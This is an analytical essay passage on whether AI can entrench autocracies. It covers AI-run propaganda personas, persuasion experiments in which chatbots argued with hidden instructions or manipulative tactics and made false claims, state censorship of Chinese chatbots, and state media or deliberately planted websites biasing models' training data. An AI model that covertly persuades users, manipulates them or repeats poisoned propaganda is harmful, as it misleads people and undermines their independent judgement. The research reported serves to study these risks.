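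AI can also recruit real people. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe "cyborg propaganda", in which a campaign's app writes a different post for each supporter, in a style like their own, to publish under their own name. According to Ohlberg, China already has an app for sharing approved material about Xinjiang with one click. If the town council asked Dorota to publish a few lines of praise that a model had written in her style, her customers would recognise her name and her way of writing. No software could expose her as a fake, because she is a real person. She would be falsifying her preference, and the AI would help her do it convincingly.

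### Plans and deployments

Much of the alarm about AI personas goes back to one leak. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the documents included files on 2,000 American public figures and described realistic personas that adapt to the people they talk to. Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson told The Record that AI-generated propaganda "is here". GoLaxy denied the allegations when the *New York Times* asked about them, and parts of its website disappeared.

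The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports the findings of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that also analysed the documents. GoLaxy's listed clients included China's internet regulator and an army unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The company planned at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, and described hundreds of automated accounts that staff could direct from one dashboard. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four actual accounts to GoLaxy. Part of the evidence was that the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

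Four accounts are far fewer than an army of personas, though there may be many more, since good fakes are hard to find. But some of the material seems to be a sales pitch to senior figures at the Academy, and its writers had reason to exaggerate. Kunst and colleagues describe GoLaxy's campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan as documented. Ohlberg is more cautious, writing that the known accounts are at an early stage, that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing and that most commenting systems in China still depend on human operators. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money.

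AI companies have better evidence of what people have actually done, at least with their own products. OpenAI disrupted ten operations in three months, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). One of them, probably Chinese, used ChatGPT to write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned two more groups of accounts, also probably from China (OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026)).

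Propagandists also use chatbots for ordinary office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iran's propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the principles behind their campaigns and to help arrange the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor at Russia's state outlet Sputnik used Claude to produce articles.

These cases are a biased sample because a company can catch only people who use its own service. A ministry that runs a Chinese model such as DeepSeek on its own computers would not appear in an OpenAI report. The companies are therefore likely to miss most of a government's efforts to influence its own citizens, which are the efforts that matter most for permanent rule.

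There is much less evidence that these operations change opinions than that they exist. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) says researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated and deceptive, and reports that campaigns now produce material faster and on a larger scale. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such tools can increase output without making it less credible. But readers can find an article credible without changing their opinions. DiResta accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says whether they influence public opinion is still an open question.

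### If everyone expects fakes

Fabricated crowds could backfire. Once people know that a machine can invent a thousand supporters, they may stop treating online praise as evidence of support, even when it comes from a government's real admirers.

Something like this had already happened in China before language models arrived. A well-known nationalist blogger, who probably meant what he wrote, was among the people internet users accused of working for the government. If readers dismiss sincere supporters as hired ones, they will think the government less popular than it is. That is the opposite of what the government wants, and it might make some readers bolder.

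But people discount criticism of the government as well as praise. The same accusers named a blogger who criticised the Chinese government on a site hosted abroad. When an anonymous account writes that the whole factory is ready to strike, a suspicious reader has to wonder whether the author is a colleague, a foreign agent or the police setting a trap. If readers assume that half of the opposition's posts are fake, the effect is the same as in Kuran's ten-person example, where censors hid half of the opposition and the revolt never started.

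In a quiet country, distrust of both sides hurts the opposition more than the government. An opposition needs people to take a risk, and most will do so only if they have good reason to think that others will join them. The government needs them only to carry on as before. It can also display its strength without anonymous accounts, through such things as parades, police and portraits in shop windows.

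Schroeder and colleagues describe two further consequences of distrust. Attention may shift to famous people and verified outlets, which could help professional journalism in a democracy, but in a one-party state those outlets mostly belong to the party. People may also withdraw into private groups, where they know who is speaking. This could hurt the government, because friends who trust each other can be frank. But a potential protester needs to know how many other groups feel the same way, and can't learn that from a group of thirty friends.

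Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news that a campaign was fake spreads doubt about everything else. General distrust probably hurts the opposition more than the government while a country is calm, but this conclusion comes from reasoning about incentives, not from measurement.

In a crisis the balance could change, because people will also discount the government's messages when it needs them to believe that the banks are safe or that a vaccine works. A large crowd in the streets, like those in Leipzig in 1989, is also much better evidence than anything online. Convincing fake video would not fool people who could see the crowd from their windows, though it could make people in other cities doubt reports of it.

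## How strongly can AI change political views, and for how long?

Fabricated crowds mainly influence what people believe about each other, whereas a chatbot can influence private preferences directly by arguing with one person for as long as that person will listen. Amodei's fear of mass brainwashing rests largely on this ability. Researchers have tested it in randomised experiments, the main ones involving about 100,000 people.

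Most of these experiments follow a similar design. People rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare their answers with those of people who had no such conversation. An effect of ten points means that the average answer moved from, say, 40 to 50, not that one person in ten changed sides.

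### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on average across conditions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

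Persuading people to support a presidential candidate was harder. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by two to three points, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). That is still more than political advertising usually achieves. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

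Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that Lin's team found larger effects when it repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest shift, of more than ten points, was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This may be because few people had given much thought to psychedelics, while most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump years earlier.

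*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and health. For a stricter test, the comparison group read cards whose arguments leaned the same way as the chatbot's, so any difference came from the chatbot and not just from hearing one side.

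The researchers also tested two versions of the chatbot with the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive anyone. On public policy, both versions changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition. Neither had a detectable effect on whether people gave money to the cause.

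The manipulative version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies on policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version, yet the two were about equally effective. In the health task, however, only the manipulative version made more people switch sides than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change in one group with the odds in another, so readers can't compare them directly with the point shifts in the other experiments. They surveyed people only in the same session, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

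In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones. This may be the study's most useful result for the question of autocracy, because nearly all the other evidence comes from Europe and North America and may be a poor guide to how people would respond in China or Russia.

### Why chatbots persuade

Chatbots persuade mostly by supplying many facts, or things that look like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing a lot of information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's values did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

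A later experiment compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly on ten British policy questions. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for weeks.

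The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI wins because it is fast and has more information to draw on, rather than because it exploits a psychological weakness that human persuaders have missed.

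Models that make more claims also make more false ones. Fact-checking for the 2025 study rated 81% of all claims accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when researchers told it to focus on information, compared with 78% under other strategies. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

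Making false claims does not seem to make an AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiment, people who heard a larger share of false claims were also hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. A government could therefore use either true or false claims, but might often prefer true facts that favour its side, since nobody can later expose them as lies.

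Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. A government could therefore do the same without the best AI. The method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, which were already persuasive.

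Larger models are more persuasive, but the gains are modest. In the 2025 study, a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions about 1.6 points more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

**Personalisation.** So far, tailoring messages to the listener has made little difference to how persuasive they are. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's initial opinions and reasons and, with some methods, details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

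*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) provides some evidence on the other side. People rated messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive, and were willing to give slightly more money to politicians who used them. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

These results also come from personalisation based on a short questionnaire rather than years of private conversation, so they do not rule out the kind that Amodei describes. Even a method with little effect on the average person could be useful to a ruler. Margaret Roberts told her fellow China scholar Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that targeting might have an effect on a few people who are really important. Coups have removed many autocrats, so a ruler might care more about the opinions of a few dozen generals than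 about those of millions of farmers.

### How much is left months later

Early evidence suggested that AI's persuasive effects can last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it, and they were still less inclined to believe it two months later. The summary of a later podcast with Rand attributes the result to evidence-based dialogue (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *The Persuasion Machine*).

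Political opinions seem to slip back faster:

| Persuader and subject | Time until follow-up | Share of the first effect that was left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | one month | 36–42% |
| Chatbots on American presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues, 2025) | one month | about a third |
| Newer models on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
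| Human persuaders on the same policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 5%, which could be chance |

In the third row, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). In a separate part of that experiment, the AI persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, people made a new decision about donating, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on it.

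The effect shrank by six-sevenths within a year, much faster than the 10% a year in the earlier example of fading and renewal. But some of it remained, even though it came from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for months. So the experiments probably did change people's private preferences.

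The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted better because those conversations corrected mistakes about facts. Someone who learns why a story is false has little reason to go back to it, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy. If so, belief in a ruler's false story would probably not last as well, at least while people can hear the story contradicted.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

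A government would use AI to persuade people repeatedly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of repeated contact so far, a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of the assistant.

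For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other groups used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, some people in these groups had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly about basic income.

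| | Shift on a five-point scale | Shift in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point, which could be chance |
| One open conversation | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the effects in the first column are about 1 point for the eight weeks of hints and 12 points for the open conversation. The hints had almost no effect, and the conversation was about as persuasive as those in Britain.

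Part of the reason is that the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who got the message moved by only about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a real argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

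The effect may also have faded within days. It was about three times as large among people who had given the assistant an opportunity to influence their views in the 24 hours before the final survey as in the whole group. This comparison is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to that subgroup.

Users of the biased assistant were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much effect, and would then risk losing customers and attracting regulators. A government that has blocked competitors would not have to worry about either risk.

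The experiment may also understate what a determined persuader could do, because the researchers kept the instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which may have made the effect larger.

### What about AI companions?

People who talk to a chatbot every evening as a friend or partner may trust it more than Velez's participants trusted an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked 992 people to talk with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some of them, the model had access to their earlier conversations or their answers to a long personal survey. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the AI, and how competent they thought it was, more than access to this personal information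 did.

This suggests that closeness can develop without clever personalisation, but the study was not about politics. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger persuasive effect among people who trusted the assistant, but the difference could have been due to chance.

No one seems to have run a trial yet on whether a long-term AI companion can change its user's political views. Such a trial would test Amodei's example of "AI girlfriends" much more directly than these experiments do. Researchers would have to recruit people who already have a companion, because a few weeks with a new one would not produce the same attachment.

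### Scarce attention and rival persuaders

Jennifer Pan, who studied Chinese censorship and fabricated posts with Roberts and Gary King, told Truex that she worries less about AI persuasion than many others do. One reason she gave is that people have only so much attention, however much material AI produces. The other is that every party in a real election will use the same tools, so the effects may not show up in how people vote.

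Velez's experiment supports the point about attention, as do figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, adds that people are sceptical of political messages in general and will find reasons to dismiss those they dislike.

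Competing persuasion can cancel out even a strong effect. If one party's chatbots move voters five points to the left and another's move the same voters five points to the right, the voters end up where they started. This happens only if both sides reach the same people and argue about equally well, and a one-party state may have no other side. NTV's effect in Russia shows how much a single rival can matter.

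Pan accepts this exception. She told Truex that if people come to rely on a small number of models for their knowledge of the world, whoever controls those models "has a lot of sway".

A government monopoly on chatbots would remove competing ones, but it would not make people pay attention. In Velez's experiment, the assistant had very little effect on views about basic income, even though no other chatbot was arguing the opposite side and few politicians were discussing the issue. A government could make political conversations with a chatbot compulsory at school or work. But citizens of a one-party state would then hardly need to be told what the chatbot was for, and knowing its purpose could make them harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning before a conversation had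 this effect.

Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them only partly protects people. The voters in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but it still shifted their views.

### How far the experiments are from Amodei's claim

Amodei writes about models that influence people for months or years, but most of these experiments lasted a few minutes. The effect of repeated conversations might grow or level off, or the conversations might start to annoy people. In Velez's weekly surveys, the effect showed no sign of growing, but those surveys tested passing remarks. A year-long trial of weekly, open political conversations, with a follow-up long afterwards, would be expensive but quite possible.

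Years of using AI might also change people without any attempt at persuasion. *AI Epistemic Risks*, a review by Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), lists two ways this could happen. People may hand more of their thinking over to AI, and humans and models that learn from each other may end up with a narrower range of ideas. An experiment that measures opinions before and after an argument would miss both effects.

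The participants were also paid volunteers. Captive users could be easier to influence because they can't leave, or harder because they resent being there. Researchers can't force people to use a chatbot to find out, but they could study a government that introduced compulsory AI tutors one province at a time, testing the effect as Cantoni and colleagues did with China's textbooks.

Most of the experiments concerned single issues, but loyalty to a regime is broader and may include national pride, a job that depends on the party and a lifetime of habit. The small shift in views of Harris and Trump suggests that strong attachments are harder to change than opinions on a ballot measure, though the larger shifts in Canada and Poland show that views on national politics are sometimes easier to change. Researchers could ask about trust in the government or the political system instead of a single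 policy. In an autocracy, they would also need a way to detect people who only pretend to have changed their minds.

People would need more than warmer feelings towards a government to accept repression. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions. But signing a petition takes little effort or risk, and no ethics committee would let researchers test whether a chatbot can persuade people to accept their neighbours' arrest.

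Finally, everyone in these experiments went back to daily life, where they could hear other opinions. Akbulut and Elasmar's team stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the organisations invented for the study, but that kept other information out for only a few minutes. It is unclear how much of the fading over the following months is due to hearing the other side and how much is due to forgetting. A closed country would slow only the first kind of fading.

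Researchers could separate the two by sending counterarguments to only some participants after the conversation, or by comparing issues that are constantly in the news with issues that nobody mentions. Neither method would show what happens to people who have never heard another side. To learn that, researchers would have to study people who grow up with state-controlled chatbots.

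## What happens when a state controls the chatbots people ask?

State-controlled chatbots already exist. In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public must follow the government's rules on content, and people ask these chatbots about homework, travel and health as well as politics. A chatbot like this can change what people believe without arguing with them, through the facts it includes or leaves out when it answers their questions.

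### Fewer sources than before

Social media let almost anyone publish at hardly any cost, and audiences spread out across millions of writers. Margaret Roberts told Truex that AI is partly reversing this, because a few companies make the best models and everyone seems to go to them for answers. She compared this to television before cable, when most people got their information from a handful of channels that the powerful could easily co-opt.

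Chatbots are easier for a government to censor than social media, because it only has to supervise the companies that run them rather than watch millions of authors. In China, 238 AI services completed the required registration in 2024, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

Centralisation also gives power to private owners. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes how users of Twitter (now X) ask the site's chatbot, Grok, thousands of times a day whether claims are true. Whoever adjusts Grok can influence all those answers at once.

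Roberts isn't sure this will last, since more companies may enter the market. Dorota can also still get information elsewhere, for example by asking the baker about the president. But if she asks a chatbot whether other people in the country like the president, its answer may shape her perceived opinion too, and she can't see where the answer came from.

### Where a government can step in

A government can influence a chatbot at several points, from when its makers collect text to when an answer appears on the screen. China's rules cover all of them. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A more detailed national standard took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's research centre CSET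 published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The state's first opportunity to shape a chatbot is the text used to train it. Jennifer Pan pointed out to Truex that online writing in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, has already been censored and contains propaganda. Companies must filter it further. Before using a website or dataset, they must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes pornography, discrimination and breaches of copyright as well as calls to overthrow the socialist system.

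After a model has learned from this text, its developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The standard suggests that companies keep a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. If a service produces illegal content, the 2023 rules require the company to stop it, correct the model through more training and report the matter to the authorities.

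Companies also use filters. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which companies update every week. Pan saw a filter like this at work when she asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times.

Finally, the government can keep competitors out. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the rules require officials to take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

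The government leaves most of this work to companies, as it does with social media. A company that breaks the rules risks warnings, orders to correct its service and, in serious cases, suspension. Pan and Xu describe a campaign between April and July 2025. In it, the regulator reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had become better at blocking politically sensitive material. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

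The standard also discourages companies from making their chatbots refuse every political question. It calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The second group has to cover China's system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that refused all political questions would do badly. The government apparently wants chatbots to talk about the country, within limits.

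The rules may also make people careful about what they ask. Companies must warn users that they will suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal content, and must keep records of illegal use and report it. Questions to a chatbot are therefore not entirely private, and some people may ask only what they would ask in public.

### What the audits found

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They chose subjects the government was known to censor, such as protests and dissidents, and added 30 less sensitive ones for comparison. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

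When the questions were in Chinese, the refusal rates for the Chinese models were about 60% for Baichuan's, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. Most of the questions were about forbidden subjects, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal.

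Censored training text can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and foreign models. If it did, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like American ones when Pan and Xu asked in English. They refused somewhat less often in English than in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the gap with foreign models. The gap was also much narrower on less sensitive subjects. This suggests that companies deliberately restricted their models to comply with the rules.

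The timing gives weaker support to the same conclusion. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM came from an academic project, which could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

Newer Chinese models more often give the official view than refuse. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an audit for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to current models from several countries. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. We would expect this if companies were training for the 500 questions their models must not refuse, although Ozerov didn't test that explanation.

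The German company Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive subjects in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17 to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

The slant varies widely, however. When Ozerov asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes" and listed documented abuses. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese government's claims. His measure also counts any answer as slanted if it describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal point of view, so an accurate answer about something the government did well could count.

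### What a user can notice

Suppose Dorota asks a state-approved chatbot about the building contracts that went to the president's brother. If it refuses to answer, she learns that the subject is sensitive. She may also become curious, as people in China did when the government suddenly blocked Instagram.

An omission is much harder to notice. The chatbot might tell her how many schools and bridges the government has built and never mention who built them. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it described how the government manages the internet by law to create a clean online space, but left out the Great Firewall. Someone who had never heard of the firewall would have no reason to think the answer was incomplete.

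With altered framing, the chatbot mentions the awkward fact but changes how it looks. Dorota might read that foreign newspapers have attacked the brother's firm because they resent the country's success. She could notice the tone, especially if she already distrusts the president. *DeepSeek for healthcare* gives an example in which DeepSeek, asked about the Chinese government's past failings in public health, replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements".

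Chatbots can also state falsehoods. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user could disprove this in seconds with an open search engine, but perhaps not with a censored one. Pan and Xu can't tell whether a particular error like this came from censorship or from models' ordinary tendency to make things up about subjects with little coverage in their training data.

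Chinese models thus seem to be moving from the most easily noticed kind of control to less noticeable kinds, which makes them better suited to changing private preferences. Pan and Xu expect this to matter most for people who know little about politics. A well-informed user may ask about Tiananmen only to test the chatbot, while someone who is just curious may accept the answer. Chen and Yang similarly found that uncensored news changed opinions most among students who had started out less informed.

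### State media inside foreign models

A government can also influence models it doesn't control. Foreign companies train their models on text from the open internet, and governments write a lot of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text affects the models' answers.

They began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use to train models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Communist Party had scripted or with articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied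 the rest, so a developer who removed the official sites would miss most of the matching documents.

To see what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues gave an American open model, Llama 2, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. With 64,000 documents of each kind, the versions answered "Is China an autocracy?" quite differently:

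| Extra training text | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| State-controlled news that the party had not scripted | No, the system is a hybrid |
| News that the party had scripted | No, China is a democratic country |

Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment, which probably made it easy to influence. Commercial developers train their models on far more text and then fine-tune them, so the experiment shows that scripted news can have this effect but not how large the effect is in ChatGPT.

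Waight and colleagues therefore looked for signs of it in commercial models. They asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants choose the answer that was more favourable to the Chinese government. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. The 75.3% figure measures only how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, and many of the differences may have been small.

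Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in other countries when they compared 37 whose main language few people speak elsewhere. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers about the government tended to be more favourable in the country's own language than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on 2026 models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, close to the strongest possible value of −1. The newer models could also complete more phrases from Chinese state media from memory.

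Training text may not be the only reason for the language gap. A model could infer from the language of a question that the user is in China and adjust its answer. To test this, Ozerov told models which country they were working in, and some gave more favourable answers about China when told they were working for a Chinese company than for an American one. If models adapt to their users, cleaning up the training text would remove only part of the slant.

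American models may also avoid criticising some rulers. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) reports research in which major American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies. This source is an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

This weakens one way around censorship. A student in Beijing who gets past the firewall and asks ChatGPT about the Communist Party in Chinese may get a more favourable answer than someone who asks in English. But that answer is still likely to be much more critical than DeepSeek's. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek's model was the most favourable to China in both languages.

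### Planting text on purpose

None of this shows that governments set out to influence foreign chatbots. Roberts, who worked on the study with Waight, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the study is not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies want to please governments. Fortune (2026) also reports no proof that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

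Russia may have tried to do this deliberately. Roberts told Truex that it had put many websites online so that Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, would pick them up. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Tech Policy Press' *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* quotes a warning that the main purpose of such outlets is often "infecting the AI models with false claims".

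Whether the tactic works is disputed. A chatbot that repeats a false story from one of these sites may have learned it in training, which would be hard to undo. But many chatbots search the web before they answer, and may have found the story that way because no reliable outlet had covered it. In that case, the chatbot's developer can exclude the site from its searches, or a newspaper can publish a correction for the chatbot to find. Counting how often chatbots repeat the story doesn't show how they got it.

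Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. By this reasoning, a government that dominates a small language has a much better chance of influencing chatbots than one that sets up a few hundred new websites in English, which would have to compete with an enormous amount of other writing. State media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles. Uyghur speakers who ask a foreign chatbot about their own region in their own language may therefore be more exposed to their government's version of events than people who ask in English.

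Censorship also helps, by removing dissenting text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model built for European languages, warns that Russian web text on LGBT rights disproportionately reflects one state-approved view, because Russian law effectively makes it a crime to express conflicting views. The model's developers filter Russian propaganda out of their training data, but filtering can't supply the articles that Russians were afraid to write.

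### Owners and elected governments

Democratic governments also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covered only government purchases. But a company that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for both the government and the public, which would give the officials who decide what counts as neutral some influence over what the public reads.

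Governments can also influence the text chatbots are trained on. TildeOpen's developers cite Latvia's media regulator, which has restricted access to sites linked to Russian state media. Filtering out a hostile state's propaganda is easier to defend than filtering out criticism of one's own leaders, but the technique is similar, and the results depend on who chooses what to filter out.

A chatbot's owners have more direct control over what it says. Waight and colleagues mention two cases. Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic. Google stopped its model Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures it had made.

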